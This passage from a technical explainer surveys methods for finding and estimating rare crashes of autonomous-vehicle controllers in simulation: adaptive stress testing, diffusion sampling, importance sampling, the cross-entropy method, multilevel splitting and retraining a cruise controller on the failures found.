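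These results show that an adversary can crash a controller thousands of times even if that controller had no crashes in a test. They date from 2020 and concern small networks in a simple setting, so they don't show that reinforcement learning generally produces safer controllers than imitation.

### Mode collapse

Each time Kuutti and colleagues trained the adversary, it learned one way of causing crashes. In one training run, the lead car repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was approaching fast, then braked hard. In another, the lead car got the follower to slow to a low speed, then accelerated away before braking. Researchers call it *mode collapse* when a search keeps finding the same kind of failure and misses others.

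The AST reward encourages this. Once the adversary has found a crash, repeating it earns a high reward every time, while trying something else risks the penalty for a miss. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tested two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. All 25 failures that the standard method returned were of the same type, in which a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped and could do nothing to prevent the collision.

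They then added a reward for failures in which the road users followed different paths from those in earlier failures. The search again returned 25 failures. This time, the lead car was at fault for coming too close to a pedestrian in 4 of them, and the second car came too close to the first in 6. The pedestrian was still at fault in the other 15.

In a separate experiment, a crash counted as a failure only if the car had broken a set of formal rules about safe distances and proper braking. The adversary then found crashes in which the car failed to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. Both changes require someone to decide in advance what makes a failure different or blameworthy, and a poor decision will misdirect the search.

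### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Another way to avoid mode collapse is to learn the whole range of failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, do this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise, step by step, into something that resembles its training examples. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances, each with the safety score of the resulting drive. The method works as follows:

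1. Draw disturbance sequences from the base distribution, run them and score them.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, such as the least safe 30%, score at or below it.
3. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences for a requested score.
4. Request sequences with scores between the threshold and failure, then run them to find their true scores.
5. Lower the threshold using the new scores and retrain the model on all sequences so far that fall within the current limit. Repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

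For example, if the car passes other cars at distances between 2 and 30 metres in the first runs, it might come within 8 metres in all of the least safe 30%. The model then generates disturbance sequences meant to bring the car closer than that, and the next threshold might be 4 metres. Because training starts from ordinary disturbances and moves towards failure in stages, the disturbances that cause failures can stay fairly close to ordinary ones.

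Delecki and colleagues tested the method on several problems, including one with a rule-based car at an intersection. In that problem, 96 numbers described the errors in the car's view of another vehicle, and about 2 in 10,000 random sequences of these errors caused a failure. Across their test problems, they report that the method captured the variety of failures better than AST or the cross-entropy method, which shifts a simple probability distribution towards failures.

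*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also used sensor errors, and up to 21.34% of the generated samples caused a collision. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few of some common failures and too many of a rare one, but its overall failure rate was at least as high as the diffusion model's. The diffusion model's advantage was therefore in the variety of crashes rather than the number.

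### A commercial truck planner

Nearly all of these studies tested simple controllers. In July 2026, researchers from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, tried AST and diffusion-based sampling on a commercial planner (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). The planner generates possible paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules and then smooths it for safety and comfort. It is rule-based rather than learned, so the study provides evidence about the search methods but only indirect evidence about controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

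In the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. The disturbances are errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Warner and colleagues drew these errors from a bell curve that widens with distance. When the vehicle is 50 metres ahead, the lengthwise error has a standard deviation of 2 metres. They treated the curve as the worst sensor performance that a safety specification would allow, and did not measure a real sensor.

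They trained each search method on 1,000 runs and then evaluated it on 300 more.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Crash rate | Average log-probability | Average squared impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 165 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 115 |

Random sampling found no crash in just over 26 hours of simulation, although a truck driven by IDM crashed in 40.1% of runs in the same kind of test. Both search methods found crashes in fewer runs than random sampling used, even counting the training runs. The adversary succeeded in crashing the truck 94.6% of the time, but this is not an estimate of how often the truck would crash on a road.

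AST caused more frequent and more severe crashes, but it needed much less likely errors to do so. The reward explains much of this. A run without a crash reduced the adversary's reward by 5,000 points, plus 1,000 times the truck's smallest distance from another vehicle. Ignoring the distance term and treating the average log-probabilities as typical, AST's average reward is about $-2{,}870 - 0.054 \times 5{,}000$, or −3,140 points per run. For diffusion-based sampling, it is about $-1{,}491 - 0.969 \times 5{,}000$, or −6,336. By this estimate, an adversary earns more by crashing the truck almost every time with unlikely errors than by using likelier errors that usually fail. When Warner and colleagues lowered the penalty from their default of 10,000 points to 500, the crash rate fell from 96% to 45% and the average log-probability rose from −5,360 to −2,465. Penalties between these two did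 not produce a smooth trend.

AST's crashes also resembled one another. Warner and colleagues analyzed 300 of them with principal component analysis, a method for finding a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The sideways errors all followed nearly the same pattern, and the lengthwise errors fell into three groups. The truck crashed only if the errors shifted the other vehicle to the left, but the adversary also learned to add unnecessary rightward errors. Replaying an average error pattern from each group caused crashes in every scenario they tried. Engineers can therefore study a few patterns instead of hundreds of crashes, but these patterns don't reveal other ways the truck might fail.

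The diffusion model found nine crashes and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues classify four of the crashes as physically unavoidable, because the required deceleration exceeded the 7 m/s² that the truck's brakes can deliver, and the other five as planner failures. This division is uncertain, since required deceleration rises without limit as the gap closes and can exceed 7 m/s² simply because the planner braked too late. A truck closing at 10.7 m/s, the speed that corresponds to the average in the table, exceeds that limit when the gap is 8.2 metres, about 0.8 seconds before impact. In the study, the warning came on average only 0.23 seconds before the collision. Showing that a crash was unavoidable would require starting the calculation when the other vehicle began to cut in.

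Warner and colleagues also say that the diffusion-based failures were about as likely as ordinary random errors, even though 2,000 random runs produced no crash. Both can be true because the log-probability of a sequence does not measure how often sequences like it occur. Suppose the position error at each of 100 steps is an independent draw from a bell curve. A steady error of one standard deviation to the left then has about the same log-probability as a typical mix of left and right errors, because only the sizes of the errors matter. Yet the chance that 100 independent errors average that far to the left is less than one in $10^{23}$. A badly aligned sensor, however, could produce such an error continuously. The ranking of failures by likelihood therefore depends on the accuracy of the error model, which the study did not check against real sensors.

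### When a search finds nothing

The truck could still crash in some scenarios, even though it completed 2,000 runs without crashing. If one random run in 10,000 ended in a crash, 2,000 runs would still have an 82% chance of including none, and a smarter search can miss crashes too.

Kuutti and colleagues' results show that whether a search finds a crash can depend on the range of scenarios it covers and how long it runs. Their adversary never made the reinforcement-learning controller crash in 25,000 episodes with the lead car limited to 30 m/s, but did once the limit rose to 35 m/s. With a range of 17 to 35 m/s, the first crash came on average after 2,451 of the 2,500 training episodes, so a slightly shorter search could easily have found none.

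Under strict assumptions, Bayesian optimization can also provide a probabilistic guarantee of safety. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's cautious prediction is safe for every scenario in the range, the controller meets its requirements throughout that range, with a probability chosen in advance. But the tester must already know a limit on how irregularly the safety margins vary between scenarios. Nobody can read this limit off a neural network's weights, and a controller that brakes at a gap of 40 metres but not at 41 could violate it. The guarantee also covers only the simulator and the scenarios within the chosen range.

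A search that finds no faults in one controller is better evidence of safety if the same search has found faults in another. Kuutti and colleagues' adversary never crashed the reinforcement-learning controller in a speed range where it crashed the imitation controller 2,433 times. This is a good reason to prefer the reinforcement-learning controller in that range. It does not give a crash rate for real traffic, because the adversary did not make each manoeuvre as often as real drivers do.

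## Estimating the probability of a rare crash

A controller's failure probability $p_\gamma$ is the chance that a drive in ordinary traffic scores below the threshold $\gamma$. Finding crashes does not show how large this probability is. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) argue that showing failures exist is trivial in a setting as open as city driving. They think it matters more how often failures happen and which kinds are most likely.

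### The cost of random sampling

The simplest estimate comes from drawing $n$ scenarios from the base distribution, running them all and dividing the number of failures by $n$. This gives the right answer on average for any controller, but individual estimates can be far off. Each run fails with probability $p$, so the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the error relative to the quantity itself:

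$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

If each of $n$ runs fails with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $np$. Estimating $p$ with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes a million runs if one run in 10,000 fails. At 10 seconds per run, that is about 116 days of simulated driving. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

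Testing also takes more runs as the controller improves. If retraining makes crashes ten times rarer, the next test needs ten million runs for the same precision. If no run fails, the tester gets only an upper bound on the failure probability.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then reweights the results to correct for this. Suppose the lead car brakes hard in 1% of drives, and the controller crashes in 1% of those and never otherwise. The failure probability is then 0.0001. A tester who makes the lead car brake hard in half of 10,000 runs will see about 50 crashes. Hard braking is 50 times as common in these runs as in traffic, so each crash counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a crash. The estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability.

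The general rule follows from multiplying and dividing by the same quantity. If $p_0(x)$ is the probability density of scenario $x$ in the base distribution and $q(x)$ its density in the distribution that the tester samples from, then

$$p_\gamma = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(x)<\gamma\}\,p_0(x)\,dx = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(x)<\gamma\}\,\frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it by adding up the weights $p_0(x)/q(x)$ of the runs that failed and dividing by the total number of runs. In the braking example, reaching a 10% relative error takes about 20,000 runs instead of a million.

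The best $q$ would draw only failures, in proportion to how common each one is in traffic. Every run would then crash and have a weight of exactly $p_\gamma$, so a single run would give the answer. Building this distribution would require already knowing where all the failures are and their total probability, but practical methods can try to approximate it.

A poor choice of $q$ can be worse than random sampling because the results may not reveal the error. Suppose the controller also crashes once in every 10,000 drives in which the lead car brakes gently. The true failure probability is now about 0.0002. There is a 61% chance that the tester's 5,000 gentle-braking runs contain no crash. The estimate then stays near 0.0001, half the true value, but looks precise because its calculated standard error is only about 14%. If one such crash does occur, it counts as 1.98 crashes and raises the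 estimate to 0.0003.

The method also works poorly for scenarios described by many numbers, because a scenario's weight is a product with one factor per number. Suppose each number follows its own bell curve and the tester shifts every curve by half a standard deviation. Each shifted number that doesn't affect the crash then multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1.28. Three such numbers roughly double the variance, while 200 multiply it by about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which makes the method useless. The tester therefore has to shift only the numbers that affect the crash.

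### The cross-entropy method

Choosing $q$ by hand requires knowing in advance what makes the controller crash. The cross-entropy method learns it from the runs. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually bell curves, and the algorithm looks for the member closest to the ideal distribution of failures. It starts by sampling from the base distribution and then repeats three steps:

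1. Run a batch of scenarios and find the score $L$ that the worst 10% fall below. If $L$ is lower than $\gamma$, use $\gamma$ instead.
2. Give each scenario the weight $w_i = p_0(x_i)/q(x_i)$, where $q$ is the distribution that produced the batch.
3. Choose the new parameters that make the low-scoring scenarios as probable as possible, by maximising $\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) \le L\}\, w_i \log q_\theta(x_i)$.

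For a bell curve, the last step is a direct calculation in which the new mean is the weighted average of the low-scoring scenarios and the new variance is their weighted variance. Once $L$ reaches $\gamma$, the importance-sampling formula estimates the failure probability from a final batch of scenarios drawn from the fitted distribution.

Suppose the lead car's peak braking follows a bell curve with a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1, and the controller crashes whenever it exceeds 5.7 m/s², which happens about once in 10,000 drives. In the first batch, the worst 10% of scenarios have peak braking above about 3.3 m/s², with an average of about 3.8. The second batch is therefore centred on 3.8, the third on about 4.6 and the fourth on about 5.3. By then a useful share of the runs crash, even though the first batch probably contained no crashes.

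A single bell curve can miss crashes when the controller has two separate ways to fail. Suppose it also crashes when another car cuts in very close. The curve has only one centre, and if the first low-scoring scenarios happen to include more hard braking than cut-ins, the centre moves towards hard braking. The next batch then contains fewer dangerous cut-ins. Their large weights make up for this in theory, but weights can only correct for scenarios the algorithm has drawn. Once a batch contains no dangerous cut-ins, they drop out of the average, the curve narrows around hard braking and the algorithm is unlikely to sample them again. If cut-ins cause 40% of crashes, the final estimate will be about 40% too low, and repeating the last batch will give a similarly low estimate.

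A mixture of bell curves can cover several failure regions, but the tester has to guess how many regions there are and fit each additional curve to the same limited set of low-scoring runs.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMS) does without a family of curves. It keeps a population of scenarios and moves it through ever more dangerous levels, each of which is easy to reach from the one before. With levels $\infty = L_0 > L_1 > \dots > L_K > L_{K+1} = \gamma$, the failure probability is the product

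$$p_\gamma = \prod_{k=1}^{K+1} P_0\big(f(X) < L_k \;\big|\; f(X) < L_{k-1}\big).$$

Each factor is the chance that a scenario already below one level is also below the next. The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes, so that all the factors except the last have the same known value. It needs a population size $N$, a share $\delta$ to discard at each level and a number of moves $T$:

1. Draw $N$ scenarios from the base distribution, run them and record their scores. Set the estimate to 1.
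2. Find the score $L$ that separates the safest share $\delta$ of the population from the rest. If $L$ is at or below $\gamma$, go to step 6.
3. Discard the scenarios that score above $L$, and multiply the estimate by $1-\delta$.
4. Replace each discarded scenario with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
5. Move each copy $T$ times, then return to step 2. For each move, change the copy's numbers slightly at random and run the result. Reject the change if the new score is above $L$. Otherwise accept it if the new scenario is at least as common in the base distribution as the old one, and if it is less common, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities.
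6. Multiply the estimate by the share of the population that scores below $\gamma$, and stop.

The result is

$$\hat{p}_\gamma = (1-\delta)^K \times (\text{final share of failures}).$$

The acceptance rule in step 5 makes the copies spread out over the scenarios below $L$ in proportion to how common those scenarios are in traffic. Without the rule, the population would drift towards whatever causes crashes, however unlikely, as an adversary's disturbances do.

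For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the number of levels is about $\ln(0.0001)/\ln(1-\delta)$, which is about 87 if the algorithm discards 10% of the population at each level ($\delta = 0.1$) and about 13 if it discards half ($\delta = 0.5$). Using fewer levels doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. With a population of 1,000, and assuming that ten moves per copy are enough to make it independent of its original, discarding 10% takes about 88,000 runs and gives a relative error of about 10%. Discarding half takes about 66,000 runs and gives an error of about 11.5%. In both cases, random sampling would need nearly 12 times as many runs for the same precision.

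AMS loses its advantage over random sampling when failures are common. At a failure probability of 1 in 10, the same calculation for the 10% version gives about 23,000 runs, and drawing 23,000 random scenarios would give an estimate with about a sixth of the variance. The two methods have equal variance for the same number of runs when the failure probability is roughly 1 in 350. These figures are optimistic for AMS, because small moves often leave a copy close to its original, and near-duplicates provide less information than the same number of independent scenarios.

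AMS also relies on near misses leading towards crashes, and Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they always do. They argue that many test methods assume an automated driving system is *rational*, meaning that if it passes a hard test it will also pass easier ones. They tested eight open driving systems and found that most either lacked this property or behaved inconsistently when started from intermediate points of a manoeuvre they had completed. Suppose a camera network fails to recognise one kind of trailer. The car drives into it from any distance, while scenarios with slightly different trailers score as perfectly safe. AMS would probably discard those safe scenarios at the first level and never come near the failure. Random sampling would find the trailer as often as it occurs in the base distribution, so it is worth running some random scenarios alongside any faster method.

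### The 2019 test of OpenPilot

Norden and colleagues applied AMS to OpenPilot, which people were already using on public roads. They ran 10-second simulations of six cars on a highway, one driven by OpenPilot and five by a model of human drivers. A run counted as a failure if TTC fell below 0.1 seconds. At that threshold, a car closing at 5 m/s is half a metre from the one ahead, so a failure is effectively a crash.

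The estimated failure rate was about one in 10,000 runs, or one in 1,250 miles. That works out to an eighth of a mile per run and, at an average speed of about 45 miles per hour, one failure in about 28 hours of driving. For rare failures, the AMS estimates had a lower variance than random sampling with the same number of runs. Random sampling did better at thresholds where failures were more common, as expected from the arithmetic above.

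The simulated rate of one failure in 1,250 miles, which would be alarming for a car with no driver, is not OpenPilot's crash rate on the road. The simulation had no driver to take over and no radar, which OpenPilot used on real cars together with the camera to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. The missing radar could plausibly account for a good part of the failures. The simulation could also understate the rate, because its camera images showed a simulated highway and its traffic model may have left out situations that confuse the system on real highways.

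OpenPilot in 2019 also differed from the controllers in most reinforcement-learning research. A neural network interpreted the camera images, and a conventional controller then computed the steering and acceleration. The test therefore shows that splitting works on a complete driving system with a learned component, treated as a black box. It provides little evidence about how often a controller trained by reinforcement learning would fail.

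### Neural bridge sampling

A year after the OpenPilot test, Sinha and O'Kelly, who had both worked on it, published a method that replaces the sharp levels of AMS with gradual ones. In neural bridge sampling, a scenario that has not reached failure stays in the population with a reduced weight. At stage $k$, the algorithm samples scenarios in proportion to

$$\rho_k(x) = p_0(x)\,\exp\big(-\beta_k \max(0,\, f(x)-\gamma)\big).$$

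At $\beta_0 = 0$ this is the base distribution. As $\beta_k$ grows, scenarios safer than the threshold lose weight, while those that fail keep their full weight. If the score is the minimum TTC and the threshold is 0.1 seconds, a scenario with a minimum of 2.1 seconds keeps 14% of its original weight at $\beta = 1$ and less than 0.005% at $\beta = 5$.

The failure probability is again a product, this time of the ratios by which the total weight shrinks from one stage to the next. To estimate each ratio, the algorithm compares samples from both stages with an intermediate "bridge" distribution, the geometric mean of the two stages' distributions. The comparison is accurate only if the stages overlap. Adding more stages would increase the overlap, but each stage requires more simulator runs. Sinha and colleagues instead train a neural network at each stage to stretch and bend the space of scenarios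 until the samples resemble a standard bell curve. The transformed stages then overlap well, even if their original scenarios were very different.

A smooth weight also lets the algorithm use the gradient of the safety score, which shows how to change the scenario slightly to make the drive more dangerous. AMS moves scenarios at random and rejects the bad moves, whereas neural bridge sampling can move them towards failure and correct for the bias this introduces. Using the gradient goes beyond strict black-box access, because a simulator that returns only a score doesn't provide one. For such simulators, Sinha and colleagues suggest computing the gradient from a surrogate model, which again raises the question of how accurate the surrogate is.

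Sinha and colleagues report that their method outperformed competing techniques on problems including two learned controllers for autonomous navigation and the design of a rocket. In one experiment, they took a system that other researchers had formally verified as safe and estimated how sensitive it was to a change in its environment. A proof holds only for the environment it assumes, and the estimates have the same weakness because the method treats the base distribution as known. A possible remedy, which they mention but do not include in their method, is to calculate the worst failure probability over a set of slightly altered base distributions.

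### Dense reinforcement learning for testing

All these methods struggle with long drives in dense traffic, where a scenario consists of many decisions by many drivers. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in *Nature* in 2023 by combining importance sampling with a trained adversary. Their central idea is to interfere with the traffic only at the few moments when doing so could matter.

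The mathematics is easiest to follow in a later paper from Feng's group, by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\phi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that human drivers in traffic situation $s$ choose manoeuvre $a$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the probability of a crash if they do. The best importance-sampling distribution for the simulated drivers is

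$$\psi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a)\,\phi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} Q^*(s,a')\,\phi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in 1% of such situations, with a 20% chance of a crash, and drives on in the other 99%, with a 0.01% chance of a crash. The formula makes the simulated driver brake hard 95% of the time, and a crash that follows hard braking gets a weight of about 0.01 for that decision. When no manoeuvre could lead to a crash, the tester lets the drivers behave naturally, and the weight for that moment is 1. If a drive has hundreds of harmless decisions and two critical ones, only two factors in its weight differ from 1, which avoids the very high variance that comes from altering every decision.

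The crash probabilities $Q^*$ are unknown, and learning them from ordinary traffic is hard because of the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described. Dense reinforcement learning therefore starts drives in situations already known to be critical, deletes every uncritical moment from the recorded drive and joins the moments that remain. If a drive has 100 time steps and only the last eight before the crash were critical, the learning algorithm receives a sequence of only those eight. It can then link the crash to the decision that caused it without passing the signal back through the 92 uncritical steps.

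The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes tests of this method with a physical automated car at Mcity, an urban test site in Ann Arbor, and on a highway test track in Ypsilanti. The surrounding vehicles were virtual, so they could cut in or run a red light without putting anyone at risk, and a collision would do no damage. Because the car's cameras can't capture virtual vehicles, such a test covers its decisions and physical response better than its ability to see.

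The press release gives the gain as a factor of 1,000 in its headline and "thousands of times" in its text, and it also reports a 99.99% cut in the miles required, which is a factor of 10,000. Any of these would be far larger than the factor of 12 calculated above for AMS, but they can't be compared with it directly. Random sampling needs more samples in proportion to how rare crashes are, so any method that avoids this will show a bigger speed-up on a rarer event. The release puts the distance that cars would have to drive on real roads at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which a 99.99% cut would reduce to between tens of thousands and tens of millions.

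These gains depend on knowing which moments are critical for the particular car under test. The tester usually works this out beforehand on a stand-in controller. Yang and colleagues point out that if the real controller is unsafe in situations that the stand-in handles well, the test will rarely create those situations and may underestimate the crash rate. This is the gentle-braking problem in a form that is harder to notice. The researchers combine several stand-ins and adjust how much each one contributes as results from the real controller come in. In simulated overtaking manoeuvres, the combination needed fewer tests than either natural traffic or a test built on one stand-in. But the algorithm treats a situation as critical only if at least one stand-in could crash in it, so a neural network with an unusual weakness that none of the stand-ins share could still pass with a low estimated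 crash rate.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has put more effort into the base distribution. Song and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Ji and co-authors that first learns a distribution of car-following scenarios from recorded traffic and then applies *subset simulation*, which is what structural engineers call multilevel splitting. They commonly discard 90% of the population at each level, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 is the product of only four factors. The method also adapts the size of the random moves as it runs. If the moves are too large, nearly all of them land in safe scenarios and the algorithm rejects them, and if they are too small, the copies stay close to where they started.

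Learning the distribution from data removes some guesswork, but the learned distribution is least reliable for the rare events that matter most to the estimate. A set of 10,000 recorded car-following episodes contains about one example of an event that happens once in 10,000 episodes, so the model has to extrapolate from milder cases. A small error in how quickly the model's probabilities fall as braking becomes more extreme can change the estimated failure probability severalfold.

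The practitioners whom Song and colleagues consulted said they already used similar techniques in scenario-based testing. They named the high number of dimensions as the main limitation, noting that even simple driving situations take many numbers to describe. Published studies often leave it unclear which of those numbers they vary.

At NASA, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) combined reinforcement learning with the kind of random moves that AMS uses, to generate rare failures and estimate how likely each type is. They argued that engineers often have no option except random sampling that they refine by hand. Estimating the probability of each type of failure separately helps engineers decide which fault to fix first, even when the total probability is uncertain.

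Few of these estimates can be checked, since the true failure probability of a realistic system is unknown. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, published in April 2026, includes a cruise-control problem simple enough to check. The paper starts from a set of speeds and gaps from which the following car should always be able to avoid a crash, assuming it can brake at 8 m/s². The simulated car brakes at only 3 m/s², so some of the supposedly safe starting points lead to a collision within the 10-second run. Because the simulation treats the cars as moving points, it is fast enough for 100 million random runs, which gave a failure probability of 0.00845, with a standard error of about 0.1% of that value.

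The failures lie in a small region near the edge of the set. A Gaussian process learns this region from a limited number of runs so that importance sampling can concentrate there. In the paper's comparison, this estimate quickly approached the true value, while a standard bound calculated from random samples varied a good deal. But a failure probability of 0.00845 is nearly one run in 100, and random sampling would estimate it to within 10% in about 12,000 runs. This probability is also an average over starting points drawn uniformly from the set, regardless of how often each occurs on a road. In the paper's second example, a quadrotor drone, the learned region left out some of the failures. An estimator can correct for these omissions only if it keeps sampling outside the learned region, and each failure it finds there will carry a large weight.

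## Retraining a cruise controller on the failures found

Dangerous scenarios found in a search can also be used for training. In a cruise-control study published in 2022 and revised in 2023, Dagdanov and colleagues trained a controller, searched for scenarios in which it came close to crashing, trained it again on what the search found, and repeated the cycle. They did this with five different search methods and compared the resulting controllers.

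### The simulated car and its reward

The controller is a neural network with two layers of 64 units each. It turns five inputs into one throttle-or-brake command ten times a second. Each drive involves only two cars and lasts at most 25 seconds. Four numbers define a scenario: the controlled car's starting speed (10 to 40 m/s), the starting gap (10 to 120 metres), and the lead car's starting speed and target speed. Neither car brakes harder than 4 m/s².

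If $T$ is the time gap in seconds, $v$ the car's speed and $j$ its jerk, the reward for one step without a crash is

$$R = g(T) - 0.5\,|j| + 5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}, \qquad g(T) = \begin{cases} -1/T & \text{if } T < 0.8 \\ T & \text{if } 0.8 \le T \le 2.0 \\ -T & \text{if } T > 2.0. \end{cases}$$

A crash earns −10 and ends the drive. (The paper prints the jerk without absolute-value signs but describes the term as a penalty.) Here is what the formula gives for a car driving without jerk, taking 40 m/s as the top speed:

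| Speed | Gap | Time gap | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 2.0 s | 5.75 |
| 30 m/s | 66 m | 2.2 s | 1.55 |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 0.5 s | 1.75 |
| 15 m/s | 60 m | 4.0 s | −2.13 |

The reward is highest just before a sharp drop. A car following at 2.2 seconds gets more than 4 points less per step than one following at 2.0 seconds, and slightly less than one tailgating at half a second. The last row shows a car that has braked hard and let the lead car get away, and it loses points until it catches up.

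Braking itself also lowers the controller's reward. If the jerk deduction uses the units that the paper lists, the controller loses 20 points by going from no braking to the full 4 m/s², however gradually it does so. That is twice the explicit penalty for a crash. After a crash the controller also loses all its later rewards, but the study's discount factor of 0.95 shrinks these quickly. At ten steps per second, a reward three seconds away counts for only 21% of its value. Following at the ideal gap at 30 m/s forever is worth 115 points, so a crash three seconds away at that speed lowers the reward by at most about 27 points (21% of the sum of 115 and the 10-point crash penalty). The controller loses the 20 points for braking almost at once. It therefore has a reason to brake in time, but a weaker one than an engineer might expect from a reward that penalises crashes.

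Retraining changes how often the controller encounters danger, but keeps this formula and its balance between safety, speed and comfort the same.

### How PPO changes the weights

During training, the controller draws each action from a bell curve centered on its network's output, so it sometimes brakes a little earlier or later and PPO can learn which worked better.

PPO then compares the new controller with the one that collected the data. The ratio $r_t$ is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the new controller gives to an action divided by the probability that the old one gave it. PPO looks for the weights that maximise

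$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the action's advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

Suppose early braking had an advantage of +6. Making it 10% more probable raises this term from 6 to 6.6, and making it 20% more probable raises it to 7.2. Beyond that, the term stays at 7.2 and no longer pushes the probability up. For an action with an advantage of −6, the gain stops once the action has become 20% less probable. PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, which matters when an update has moved an action's probability the wrong way. If the bad action has become 50% more probable, the clipped term is −7.2 and the unclipped term is −9. PPO uses −9, so the term still pushes the probability back down.

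Clipping keeps one unusually good or bad drive from changing the controller too much. It also means that training on a single crash can't fix a fault, so the controller has to meet similar situations over many updates. PPO learns from drives by the current controller, which makes recordings of crashes by earlier versions of little use for training. The study therefore stores the four numbers that define each scenario and has each new version of the controller drive it again.

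### One generation

Generation 0 starts with random weights and trains for 300,000 steps on scenarios drawn uniformly from the ranges above. That is a little over eight hours of simulated driving, or 1,200 full-length drives (more if some end early in a crash).

The chosen search method then runs the controller through 8,192 scenarios to find those with the lowest minimum TTC. All 8,192 go into a library, including the ones in which nothing happened. Generation 1 starts from Generation 0's weights and trains for another 300,000 steps with scenarios from the library. A new search tests the updated controller and fills a second library. This cycle repeats up to Generation 3, by which point each controller has trained for 1.2 million steps.

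The searches take more simulation than the training. If every run lasts the full 25 seconds, 8,192 runs take about 2 million steps, nearly seven times as many as the training in one generation. All five methods had the same number of runs, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. But the study didn't test using the search steps for additional training instead, so it can't show that searching is the best use of a simulator.

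### The sampling rule

The two versions of the paper differ on how the libraries enter the training. In one, half of the later drives start from uniformly drawn scenarios and half from the libraries. In the other, all of them start from the libraries. In both, newer libraries get more weight. With libraries numbered from 0 to $G$, and half of the drives coming from them, library $k$ supplies the share

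$$P_k = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{k+1}{1 + 2 + \dots + (G+1)}.$$

Generation 3 has three libraries to draw on, so $G = 2$ and the sum is 6. The shares are 1/12, 2/12 and 3/12:

| Training stage | Uniform | Library 0 | Library 1 | Library 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| Generation 2 | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% | – |
| Generation 3 | 50% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 25% |

If all drives come from the libraries, the library shares double. (In the all-library version, the printed sum stops at $k+1$ instead of $G+1$. This is presumably a mistake, because it would give three libraries shares of 100%, 67% and 50%.) Once the rule has picked a library, every scenario in it is equally likely to be selected.

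The weights favor the latest library so that the controller learns from its most recent mistakes. Older failures still appear at a lower rate, which should make the controller less likely to forget how to handle them. But the newest library's share shrinks if the cycle continues. With $n$ libraries, it supplies $1/(n+1)$ of the drives, which is 25% for three libraries but only 9% for ten.

Training also uses very little of what the searches produce. If Generation 3 consists of about 1,200 drives, roughly 300 come from the newest library, less than 4% of its 8,192 scenarios. The share of dangerous scenarios in the library therefore determines how many the controller is likely to train on. If, for illustration, 2% of the scenarios from random sampling were dangerous and 60% of those from AMS were, the 300 drives would include about 6 dangerous ones with random sampling and 180 with AMS. The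 controller, the reward and the amount of training are the same for all five methods, so the methods differ mainly in how many dangerous scenarios they supply and how varied those scenarios are.

Storing every scenario may help, because near misses are informative too. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that training on near misses together with crashes improved safety by up to 90%, though the typical gain may be smaller. It is harder to justify storing scenarios that always end safely or always end in a crash, whatever the controller does.

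### Collisions after three generations

Dagdanov and colleagues first tested each generation on uniformly drawn scenarios and found fewer collisions after each round of retraining. To build a harder test, they ran the cross-entropy method, Bayesian optimization and AMS against all the Generation 3 controllers, then randomly selected 1,000 of the resulting scenarios in which TTC had fallen below 5 seconds.

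| Search method used for retraining | Collisions in 1,000 risky scenarios |
|---|---|
| Grid search | 328 ± 21 |
| Random sampling | 182 ± 15 |
| Bayesian optimization | 137 ± 17 |
| Cross-entropy method | 105 ± 25 |
| AMS | 27 ± 12 |
| None (rule-based IDM) | 0 |

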